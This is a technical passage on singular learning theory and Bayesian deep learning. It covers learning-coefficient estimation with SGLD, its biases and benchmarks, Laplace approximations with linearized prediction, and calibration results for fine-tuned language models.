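At a regular minimum, the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models. At a degenerate minimum, λ replaces d/2.

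The posterior favours the neighbourhood with the lower free energy, which depends on both loss and λ. Suppose one minimum has a mean loss 0.005 lower than a second, but a λ larger by 10. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces the first minimum's free energy by 5 and the larger λ raises it by 69, so the posterior favours the second. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 500 and the increase is 115, so the posterior favours the first. Among minima that fit equally well, the most degenerate neighbourhoods take a larger share of the posterior as n grows. *Math for AI safety* adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to the gradient descent that trains real networks.

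The estimator follows from differentiating the free energy. With t in place of n, the formula reads F(t) ≈ tL(w*) + λ log t when m = 1. Differentiating the integral with respect to t gives exactly the posterior average of the loss, E[L], and differentiating the right-hand side gives L(w*) + λ/t. Therefore

λ̂ = t (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Lau and colleagues average over the localized posterior using SGLD. They set t = n/log n, the choice for which Sumio Watanabe proved a related result. With a million examples, t is about 72,000.

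### Bounds from the Hessian's rank

The coefficient λ is at least R/2, where R is the rank of the Hessian, or the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. In the coordinates of the splitting lemma, the excess loss is ‖u‖² + g(v), where u has R components and g has no quadratic terms. Near a minimum g cannot be negative, so the excess loss is at least ‖u‖², which has coefficient R/2. A larger loss leaves less low-loss volume, so its coefficient cannot be smaller. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves this bound for every local minimum of an analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point.

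The same decomposition gives a ceiling. A leading cubic term in g would make the loss fall on one side of the minimum, so g starts at fourth order at the earliest and is at most a constant times ‖v‖⁴. Each of the d − R components of v then contributes at most 1/4:

R/2 ≤ λ ≤ R/2 + (d − R)/4.

For w⁴, with R = 0 and d = 1, the bounds are 0 and 1/4, and the true value sits at the ceiling. A product of weights behaves differently. The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero along both axes. At the point (1, 0) the Hessian has rank 1, the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4, and the true value is 1/2. At the origin the Hessian is zero, so the bounds are 0 and 1/2. The area within the square from −1 to 1 where the loss is below τ is

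4√τ (1 + ½ log 1/τ),

so λ is again 1/2, this time with multiplicity 2. Half the rank is therefore exactly right at (1, 0) and zero at the origin, although the coefficient is the same at both.

The logarithm in this area also makes the estimator converge slowly. For a uniform prior on the square, t × mean loss is approximately 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96), which is 0.41 at t = 10,000 and only 0.45 at t = 100 million. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses both u² and u²v² as test cases for this reason. Both have λ = 1/2, but at t = 10,000 the correct estimate for u²v² is below 1/2, so a perfect sampler would appear to have an error of nearly a fifth when compared with λ.

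The coefficients can be computed exactly for every two-weight loss of this kind. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives them for products of even powers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that terminates with the exact value for any polynomial in two weights.

### Where the rank falls short in a linear model

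Muta and Imaizumi compare rank and coefficient in two models without nonlinearities. The first, reduced-rank regression, multiplies an input by a matrix V and then by a matrix U, with a narrow hidden layer between them. Their example has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and 26 weights. The function to learn needs only one hidden unit, and there are several ways to cancel the effect of the other. The second model is a linear network of three matrices with layer sizes 5, 3, 2 and 1. Its target is the zero function, which results from setting any one of the matrices to zero.

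| Minimum | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, spare unit's incoming weights zero | 14 | 14 |
| Regression, spare unit's outgoing weights zero | 21 | 21 |
| Regression, both sets zero | 12 | 14 |
| Linear network, last matrix zero | 2 | 2 |
| Linear network, middle matrix zero | 3 | 3 |
| Linear network, first matrix zero | 5 | 5 |

Muta and Imaizumi derive a formula that gives λ = 1 for the linear network whose last matrix is zero. They give the value as 1/2 in their description of the experiment, but their theorem rules that out because the rank is 2.

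The working hidden unit accounts for 12 constrained directions at all three regression minima. If the spare unit has nonzero outgoing weights, its three incoming weights must stay near zero. The working unit can compensate for a change in one combination of them, so this adds 2 constraints. If only the spare unit's incoming weights are nonzero, its ten outgoing weights must stay near zero, which adds 9 constraints by the same reasoning. In both cases the loss rises quadratically and λ equals half the rank.

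When the spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the unit adds a loss term of the form ‖a‖²‖b‖², where a has 2 components and b has 9. This is a higher-dimensional version of (w₁w₂)² at the origin. The term is fourth order, so its Hessian is zero in all 11 directions, but it still contributes 1 to λ. Hessian rank does not include this contribution, so by that measure this minimum is simpler than the one where only the incoming weights are zero, even though λ is 7 at both.

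### Why a lower bound becomes an overcount

At an exact minimum, half the Hessian rank can never exceed λ, but in practice counts of Hessian eigenvalues are often too high. One example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a prime p. Dmitry Vaintrob, whose essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is discussed below, and Nina Panickssery studied small networks trained on this task. These networks usually learn several independent circuits, each of which performs the addition using waves of a different frequency.

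In networks that had learned to add, SGLD estimates of λ grew linearly with p, as theory predicts, and were within a factor of two of the theoretical values. In networks of the same design that had to memorise a random table, which has no rule to learn, the estimates grew roughly as p². The number of circuits had little effect on the estimates. For the largest prime, different training runs produced between 4 and 7 circuits, but their estimates were within about 10 per cent of each other.

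Panickssery and Vaintrob observed that counting Hessian eigenvalues tends to overestimate complexity in these networks, because each additional circuit adds directions in which the loss curves upwards. To explain why the sampled estimate stays steady, they treated the low-loss region as several branches, one for each circuit or small group of circuits, that cross near the trained weights. The coefficient at such a crossing can equal that of a single branch. They cautioned that this picture is simplified, since a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than it would under this picture.

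The overcount does not contradict the bound, because the bound compares an exact rank with a limit as τ goes to zero. A trained network is close to a minimum without being at one, and few of its computed eigenvalues are exactly zero. The analyst must choose a cutoff, and every eigenvalue above it counts as a full half, however small it is. SGLD measures the rise in loss over the much wider region that the posterior occupies at a finite t. We can see the difference by adding a slight curvature to the quartic loss:

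L(w) = w⁴ + 0.0001w².

The Hessian is 0.0002, its rank is 1, and λ = 1/2. The exact values of t × mean loss, without a spring, depend on t:

| t | t × mean loss | Half the Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10⁸ | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 10¹² | 0.50 | 0.5 |

At t = 10,000 the weight is typically about 0.06 from the minimum, where the quartic term is far larger than the quadratic one. The Hessian count is then double the effective number, though the bound still holds. Stopping training early has a similar effect. If training on the pure quartic loss stops at w = 0.01, the curvature there is 0.0012, so a count with a cutoff below this would give 1/2, although λ is 1/4.

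Muta and Imaizumi propose using 2λ̂ to set the cutoff. They tested networks with GELU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU, at weights for which the output was zero. The eigenvalues decayed too gradually to read off a rank, but the number of large ones was roughly at or below 2λ̂, with some fluctuation. In ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic, the theorem does not apply and the results did not clearly support the bound. The proposal also relies on SGLD giving an accurate λ̂, which requires a separate test.

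### Deep linear networks as a test for samplers

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss landscape is degenerate because many stacks of matrices multiply to the same matrix. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest learning coefficient among the optimal weights of such a network. Lau and colleagues found that SGLD estimates closely matched the formula across networks of up to 100 million weights. The estimates still matched when they started the sampler from weights found by ordinary training instead of an exact optimum.

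Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula provided only a lower bound on the right answer in this comparison. Lau and colleagues generated their weights at random, and the coefficient at a random optimum may be larger than the smallest one. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark constructs weights whose coefficient is known exactly. It starts with simple matrices of zeros and ones, then inserts random invertible matrices and their inverses between the layers. This makes the weights look like ordinary numbers without changing the coefficient.

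The benchmark has two kinds of starting point. At *special* weights, every layer passes on only the few signals the task requires. These are the most degenerate optima, where many branches of the low-loss set cross, and Aoyagi's formula applies to them directly. The special networks come in four sizes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights, with up to 40 layers. At *generic* weights, which are usually less degenerate, the layers have random patterns of connections. Finding the coefficient there means solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits these networks to about 10,000 weights.

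Hitchcock and Hoogland used 100 learning problems, each with a million data points. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps per estimate and discarded the first 90 per cent. The spring had γ = 1 and each minibatch had 500 examples. They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- RMSProp-SGLD, a form of preconditioned SGLD that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients;
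- Adam-SGLD, which also uses a running average of the gradients themselves;
- SGHMC, which gives the walk momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction as it goes.

They measured the relative error of λ̂ over a range of step sizes, its spread, the share of runs that failed numerically, and the share of network pairs that the estimates ranked correctly.

### How the samplers did

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate and ordered networks correctly over wider ranges of step sizes, and they had less spread for a given average error. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

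The likely reason is the conflict between steep and gentle directions described in the first section. Preconditioning shortens the steps for weights with large gradients and lengthens them for weights with small gradients. This only partly resolves the conflict, because preconditioning adjusts each weight separately and a steep or gentle direction usually combines many weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD to Adam-SGLD partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD gives estimates orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, while Adam-SGLD deteriorates gradually. They found a similar contrast between RMSProp-SGLD and plain SGLD on a four-layer language model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. No true coefficients exist for these heads, so they checked whether the estimates were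 consistent during training. Only RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves. When the step size was too large, it returned numerical errors, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

The samplers rank differently in the small networks where special and generic weights can be compared, with SGHMC and SGNHT doing best overall. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic weights but underestimated λ at special ones, and a larger step size mainly caused more runs to fail. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD overestimated λ at generic weights, though with less spread. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain the overestimates or test whether they persist in larger networks.

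Part of SGLD's shortfall may come from the target distribution. Special weights have a multiplicity above 1, so an exact average at finite t should fall below λ, as it does for u²v². At the benchmark's t of about 72,000, the exact value for u²v² would be 0.42, or 15 per cent too low. This cannot explain the whole shortfall, because the other samplers had the same target and some of them did not fall short.

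These results give an auditor more reason to trust comparisons between networks than individual values. Lau and colleagues make such comparisons with ResNet18, an image classifier whose true coefficient is unknown. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum separately and found that stronger implicit regularisation (a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum) went with a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. A constant percentage error would not alter such a trend, but an error that depends on how degenerate the weights are could, and plain SGLD showed such an error in the benchmark.

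### Step-size bias

When the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ tμ/P to the exact value of λ̂, where P = tμ + γ. A step of size ε multiplies this contribution by 1/(1 − εP/4), the factor from the first section, so λ̂ is too high when the step is too large. If the step is too small, the walk has not yet spread out along the directions of low curvature, which makes λ̂ too low.

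The two errors can cancel. Suppose γ = 1, and one direction has tμ = 9,999 while another has tμ = 10. Their correct contributions are 0.50 and 0.45, a total of 0.95. With ε = 0.0001, the expected contributions at the 900th step are 0.67 from the steep direction and 0.29 from the gentle one. The total is again 0.95, although both parts are badly wrong. An accurate λ̂ at one step size is therefore weak evidence that the samples represent the posterior. Sampling errors matter more for covariances between particular losses, which can depend on only a few directions, so the errors may not cancel. A sampler is more credible if its answer is stable over a range of step sizes and run lengths.

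Nobody can correct for this bias by formula in a real network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the SGLD estimator as probably biased even in the long run, by an amount that depends on the step size, and lists the size of that bias as an open problem. The estimator's settings also fail to carry over between networks. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applies settings fixed on a GELU network to a squared-ReLU network and gets an estimate of 157 ± 57 for the whole model. The estimate for one block of layers varies much less, at 147 ± 2. For a single dead unit, which has no effect on the output, the estimate is negative. A true coefficient is never negative, and the formula gives a negative value only when the sampled losses average less than the starting loss. This can happen when the starting weights are not a minimum, or when the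 real increase in loss is so close to zero that noise exceeds it.

### Why the convergence theorems do not apply

The quartic loss shows how a sampler can work in practice but fail the conditions of a convergence theorem. Without noise, one SGLD step on w⁴ multiplies w by 1 − 2εtw². If w² exceeds 1/(εt), the step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight further from it than before, and the next step overshoots more. With ε = 0.0001 and t = 10,000, the threshold is |w| = 1. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.058, so a run of ordinary length will almost certainly not reach the threshold. An infinitely long run eventually will, because the noise can produce a step of any size, and the usual theorems are about infinitely long runs.

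Watanabe's theorem about the estimator does not settle the matter either. It assumes exact posterior averages over a closed, bounded neighbourhood, with t growing as n/log n. A spring, however, penalises distant weights without excluding them. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge this departure from the theory and consider the central open question to be what determines the region a chain explores in practice.

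That region need not resemble the starting point. Larsson studied the continuous-time version of the walk as t becomes very large, when it can move only along the set of minima. On a loss such as (w₁w₂)², a walk that starts on one axis drifts to the origin, where the axes cross, and stays there. More generally, the walk in Larsson's limit is pulled towards more degenerate minima, although no one has yet proved that SGLD-like walks converge to this limit. A long chain without a strong enough spring could therefore measure the geometry of a more degenerate minimum than the one under study.

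The benchmark also leaves out one form of degeneracy. In deep linear networks, the learning coefficient is always half the local codimension, which is the dimension of the weight space minus that of the set of minima. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. The loss w⁴ has codimension 1 but a learning coefficient of 1/4, so the benchmark contains nothing equivalent to an isolated quartic minimum. For this reason, Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from deep linear networks to others. Good results on the benchmark are evidence that samplers can handle curved and crossing valleys, but weaker evidence that they can handle minima where the loss rises slowly in every direction.

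### Finite data and the choice of temperature

Vaintrob raises a more basic objection, which would remain even with a perfect sampler. The theory describes the limit as the number of examples grows while the number of weights stays fixed. Real networks have so many weights that the approximation's error could be very large at any realistic amount of data. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee its accuracy grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. The theory also requires exact degeneracy. If the loss rises even slightly along a valley assumed to be level, the limit is different, as it was for w⁴ + 0.0001w². Vaintrob accepts that worst-case arguments are often too pessimistic, so he gives two examples where he thinks the theory fails.

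One case is again modular addition, this time with a squared-error loss. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts that each neuron's incoming weights behave like an independent draw from a common distribution, which matches experiments. The leading part of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over that distribution. No single degenerate point determines this amount, and unlike a learning coefficient, it need not be a rational number.

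The other example approximates a trained network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory makes a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well away from zero. But in real networks, when the singular values are sorted from largest to smallest, most of them decline gradually, roughly as a power of their position in the order. According to Vaintrob, setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate at which it grows with n.

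The effect of a gradual decline is already visible in a quadratic loss. For such a loss under a localized posterior, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that in the present notation reads

λ̂ = ½ Σ tμᵢ/(tμᵢ + γ).

A direction with curvature well above γ/t contributes about a half to λ̂, and one with curvature well below γ/t contributes almost nothing. Suppose γ = 1 and a network has 50 directions of curvature 1 and 10,000 of curvature 10⁻¹². Then λ̂ is close to 25 for every t between 1,000 and 10 million. If the curvatures instead decline as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, λ̂ grows from about 78 at t = 10,000 to about 785 at t = 1 million, so no value of t in the range gives a definitive number of effective parameters.

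In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) treat this dependence on t as part of what the method measures. They use a generalisation of singular values to sequences to decompose the distribution of text into patterns called modes, each with an amplitude. Under certain assumptions, they prove that estimates of λ are insensitive to modes with amplitudes below a threshold that depends on the data. An estimate therefore describes a simplified distribution without the small modes. They call the inverse temperature t a "resolution dial" on the landscape because a larger t reveals finer structure.

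Their account answers the complaint about exactness, because a trained network's estimate can be meaningful even if the network is not at a minimum of the true loss, provided it is near a minimum of the simplified loss. The account does not restore a unique coefficient when the structure declines gradually, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same t and γ. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what explains the estimate. Vaintrob regards the sampled quantity as informative and would call it a heat capacity, after the corresponding quantity in physics, but does not assume that degenerate minima explain its value.

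A suitable resolution is hard to find in a large language model. On Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard springs moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the spring was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the prior alone determined the draws, much as it did with the strongest spring on the quartic loss. They instead perturbed one attention head or other component at a time and kept only draws from a region where the predictions stayed intact. They also evaluated a quadratic approximation on the same draws, which separated the contribution of curvature from that of higher-order terms. They conclude that a sampler that leaves this region measures the fourth-order part. If the draws have changed the model's predictions, an estimate that differs from the quadratic one may therefore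 reflect a model that no longer behaves like the trained network.

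## Laplace approximations of predictive uncertainty

Ji and colleagues had to confine their sampler to weights that preserved a language model's predictions. This section is about the predictions themselves. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about medical scans and gives each answer a probability. A doctor can rely on the probabilities only if they become less extreme when a scan is unlike those the model trained on. A single trained network often stays confident on such scans. Averaging predictions over the posterior should help, because weights that give similar predictions on the training data can give different ones elsewhere, and averaging those makes the probabilities less extreme. The Laplace approximation estimates the posterior with little computation, using one trained network and the curvature of its loss.

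### Building the Gaussian

The Hessian of a trained network is a poor source for the Gaussian's covariance because it can have negative eigenvalues. Researchers therefore use the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the Hessian of that example's loss is

JᵢᵀΛᵢJᵢ + Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ,

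where fₖ is the k-th output and Λᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first term and averages it over the data:

G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀΛᵢJᵢ.

For squared error and the usual classification loss, G has no negative eigenvalues. The dropped term is small if the network fits the data well, since ∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ is then close to zero, or if the outputs are nearly linear in the weights. The covariance of the Laplace posterior is

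S = (tG + γI)⁻¹,

with γ as before and t usually equal to n.

G has as many entries as the Hessian, so large networks need shortcuts. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones. A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores correlations between weights. A Kronecker-factored approximation represents each layer's block as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries and each factor has 10⁶. Other methods treat only some of the weights as uncertain, often just the last layer. Analysts usually choose γ after training, by cross-validation or by maximising an estimate of the data's probability under the model. Bergamin and colleagues note that this tuning matters a great deal in practice but lacks a theoretical justification.

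### Sampled weights in the real network

The obvious way to predict is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw and average the outputs. According to Bergamin and colleagues, this usually works badly even for small models. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) traces reports of the problem back to 2001 and describes it as severe underfitting, meaning the averaged predictions fit even the training data poorly.

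The two-weight network from the first section, which multiplies its input by ab and has trained weights (1, 1), shows why. At t = 10,000 and γ = 1, with the spring centred there, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.007 across the valley ab = 1 and of 1 along its tangent. A draw one standard deviation along the tangent lands at (1.71, 0.29), where the network returns half its input. The exact posterior spreads about as far, but it bends with the valley. For an input of 1, the methods give these outputs:

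| Method | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian draws, real network | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian draws, linearized network | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, real network | 1.00 | 0.014 |

A more accurate covariance would not solve the problem. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) study a wider version of this network in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. Each of its M hidden units contributes a product of two weights, and the slope is the sum of these products. Suppose the data fix the slope at 1 and every weight has prior variance 1. As M grows, the posterior variance of each weight approaches 1, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is 1/M. With M = 100, a Gaussian with these variances and covariances gives slopes with the correct mean of 1 but a standard deviation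 of 10. Under the true posterior the slope is always 1, because all 200 weights depend on one another in a way that no covariance matrix can express.

### Linearizing the network as well

The third row of the table replaces the network with its own first-order expansion at the trained weights:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w₀) + J(x)(w − w₀).

If the weights follow the Gaussian, the output for an input x is then also Gaussian, with mean f(x, w₀) and covariance J(x)SJ(x)ᵀ. In a classifier the outputs are logits, the scores the network converts into probabilities. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) samples logits from this distribution using its full covariance. It cites earlier evidence that this gives more accurate and better calibrated probabilities than closed-form approximations.

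Linearizing looks like a second approximation on top of the first, so we might expect a worse answer. But suppose the loss is squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood. The loss of the linearized network is

L_lin(w) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ, w₀) + Jᵢ(w − w₀) − yᵢ‖²,

which is exactly quadratic in w, and its Hessian is exactly G. Its gradient at w₀ equals the real network's gradient there. If w₀ minimises the real loss plus the prior's penalty, it therefore minimises the linearized loss plus the same penalty. The Gaussian with covariance S is then the exact posterior of the linearized network. For classification G is still the exact Hessian at w₀, but the loss is no longer quadratic, so the Gaussian remains an approximation.

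Sampled prediction draws weights from the posterior of one model and runs them through another, whereas linearized prediction uses the same model for both steps. Adding a second approximation can therefore improve predictions if it is consistent with the first. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) recommends linearized prediction for this reason, and Bergamin and colleagues credit the idea to David MacKay in 1992, long before anyone proved the connection with G.

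*laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, compares linearized and sampled prediction by negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average negative log-probability given to the correct answer, where lower is better. With the full curvature matrix and γ chosen by one standard criterion, linearized prediction scored 0.85 and sampled prediction scored 4.30. With last-layer curvature, the two scores were always within about 0.3 of each other, as expected, because the outputs are linear in the last layer's weights. With diagonal curvature, sampled prediction did better under two of the four ways of choosing γ.

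The diagonal result fits the explanation, because a diagonal Gaussian is not the posterior of the linearized network, so linearizing no longer makes the two steps consistent. In the two-weight example, the diagonal approximation also discards the long tangent direction and gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.01. Its draws stay close to (1, 1), so the real network's outputs are only 41 per cent too spread out.

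### Bending the samples back

Bergamin and colleagues tried a different fix, which keeps the real network but changes which weights are sampled. They treat the graph of the training loss as a curved surface over the space of weights. A draw from the usual Gaussian sets the initial direction and speed of a path that starts at w₀ and follows the straightest possible route on that surface, and the end of the path is the new sample. The path is nearly a straight line in the weights where the loss is flat, and bends back towards lower loss where the loss starts to rise.

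They illustrate this with a classifier for two classes that a straight line can separate. One draw from the ordinary Gaussian falls where the true posterior is almost zero and classifies badly. The path that starts with the same draw ends within the tail of the posterior, and its endpoint classifies well. In their experiments, the method consistently improved on the ordinary Laplace approximation and depended less on the prior. It requires more computation, because each sample involves solving a differential equation with repeated gradients and Hessian products over the training data. They reduce this computation by using a minibatch for the surface. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies related geometry to generative models.

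### Unfamiliar inputs and the prior

All these checks concern inputs like the training data, where the correct output is known. Suppose a model computes cx₁ + dx₂, and every training example has x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = 0. The data determine c but contain no information about d. On the unfamiliar input (1, 1), with t = 10,000, the output has a standard deviation of 1.0 if γ = 1 and 0.1 if γ = 100. The model is linear, so the Laplace approximation is exact and both figures are correct for their priors. The predicted uncertainty depends almost entirely on γ, and tuning γ on familiar data cannot reveal the right variance for d, because d has no effect on the output for those inputs.

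In any network, the Gauss–Newton covariance equals the prior covariance in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, as Kobialka and colleagues show. Sampling from the exact posterior would not remove this dependence on the prior, because the exact posterior also equals the prior in any direction that has no effect at all on the training outputs.

Linearizing can hide this uncertainty altogether. If we replace d with a product ab, the model computes cx₁ + abx₂. No training output depends on a or b, so the prior's penalty shrinks both to zero. There, the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are bx₂ = 0 and ax₂ = 0. The linearized network's output therefore doesn't depend on x₂, and its standard deviation on the input (1, 1) is 0.01. Under the exact posterior with γ = 1, a and b keep their prior variance of 1, and the standard deviation is 1.0.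 Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the real network gives exactly the right answer here. The pair a and b behaves like the spare hidden unit in the previous section, whose incoming and outgoing weights were all zero. An auditor who relies on linearized predictions could therefore report near-certainty on inputs with nonzero x₂, even though the model has learned nothing about the effect of x₂.

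### Comparisons with Monte Carlo posteriors

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the standard reference for a small network's posterior. It adds momentum to the walk, and it accepts or rejects each proposed move to remove the step-size bias of SGLD. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* included an early comparison of the Laplace approximation with NUTS, a self-tuning form of HMC. Murfet and colleagues froze the early layers of small networks and treated only the last one or two layers, at most 18 weights, as uncertain.

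They measured generalization error, the average divergence between the predicted and true distributions on new data. In theory, the error of exact Bayesian prediction falls as λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient, and the error from using the trained weights alone falls as C/n. Both constants equal half the number of weights in a regular model, but C is generally larger than λ in a singular one. In realisable settings, where the network could represent the truth exactly, the fitted slopes were between 0.8 and 9.7 for NUTS and between 1.4 and 10.7 for the trained weights. The slopes for the Laplace approximation were between about 1,100 and 2,200 when it was applied to the last layer, and infinite when it was applied to the last two.

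Degeneracy can explain why the Laplace approximation failed over the last two layers, but probably not why it failed over the last layer alone. The output is linear in the last layer's weights and the likelihood is Gaussian, so with a Gaussian prior the posterior over those weights is exactly Gaussian. Murfet and colleagues expected the Laplace approximation to be sound in that case. The more likely cause is how they computed or regularised the curvature. With NUTS, sampling only the last layer often gave better predictions than sampling the last two, although sampling two layers is closer to sampling the full posterior. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the singular posterior over two layers was harder to sample.

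*Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* (2026) compares a Laplace approximation with two HMC chains on a much smaller and more regular problem and finds almost no difference in calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The error was 0.026 for Laplace and 0.021 and 0.024 for the two chains. The Laplace approximation was wrong about the parameters specific to individual databases, whose true posterior was wider and shifted, but this barely affected the calibration error. However, the single best-fitting setting of the parameters scored 0.020, so the test could not have revealed much benefit from any posterior.

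HMC is too expensive for large networks, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out, so researchers turn to SGLD and its relatives. These have errors that a Gaussian may not have. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, tested SGLD on a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 examples. The posterior is exactly Gaussian there, so a full Laplace approximation would have no error at all. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, between the true posterior and a Gaussian fitted to the samples:

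| Minibatch size | Divergence, starting step 0.001 | Divergence, starting step 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.9 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 (all data) | 0.058 | 0.052 |

Exact draws would score about 0.055 because the sample is finite. SGLD is therefore accurate with large batches or small steps and badly wrong otherwise. But a step size can also be too small. On a logistic regression with a minibatch size of 64 and NUTS as the reference, the divergence was 3.5 for a starting step size of 1, 0.18 for 0.1 and 1.2 for 0.01. The runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so those with the smallest step size had probably not reached the posterior.

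### Fine-tuned language models

Language models are usually too large for a posterior over all their weights. Researchers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trained correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to some layers. Laplace-LoRA fits a factored Gaussian over the correction alone and predicts with the linearized model.

Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, compared a Laplace approximation with Langevin sampling on two models with about four billion weights each. One model answered school science questions from OpenBookQA, and the other answered yes-or-no questions about medical scans from SLAKE. The table gives averages over four training runs. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy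 across the groups. Temperature scaling is a simple non-Bayesian baseline that divides all logits by one number, fitted on held-out data.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 91.4% | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2% | 1.070 | 0.103 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2% | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 91.9% | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4% | 0.283 | 0.066 |
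| Plain Langevin sampling | 86.7% | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9% | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| Robust Langevin sampling | 92.1% | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6% | 0.254 | 0.051 |

On OpenBookQA, plain sampling was five points less accurate than Laplace and had a worse NLL, but a better ECE. The minibatches held only four examples, and Sahin and colleagues found that the gradient errors were heavy-tailed and grew with distance from the final weights. Their robust sampler, which combines several gradient estimates and clips outliers, beat Laplace on every measure. However, it updates the weights with AdamW, an ordinary training optimiser, and then adds noise, so its draws need not follow the posterior. The results show that averaging over these draws gives good predictions, but they do not measure how far the Laplace Gaussian is from the true posterior.

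Laplace-LoRA halved the NLL on OpenBookQA but made the ECE worse. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, report a similar result for the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, where the Laplace approximation lowered the NLL from 0.83 to 0.40 but raised the ECE from 0.084 to 0.159. A Gaussian that is too wide would produce this pattern, because NLL penalizes confident errors heavily, while ECE counts underconfidence as much as overconfidence. With the 0.6-billion-weight model on the harder ARC-Challenge, however, the Laplace approximation cut the ECE from 0.363 to 0.057.

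Comparisons with deep ensembles are just as mixed. A deep ensemble averages several networks trained from different random starts, so it can cover separate valleys of the loss, while a Laplace approximation covers only one. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that Laplace methods typically perform worse than ensembles. But on ARC-Challenge with the 0.6-billion-weight model, an ensemble of ten LoRA corrections had an ECE of 0.245, over four times that of the Laplace approximation.

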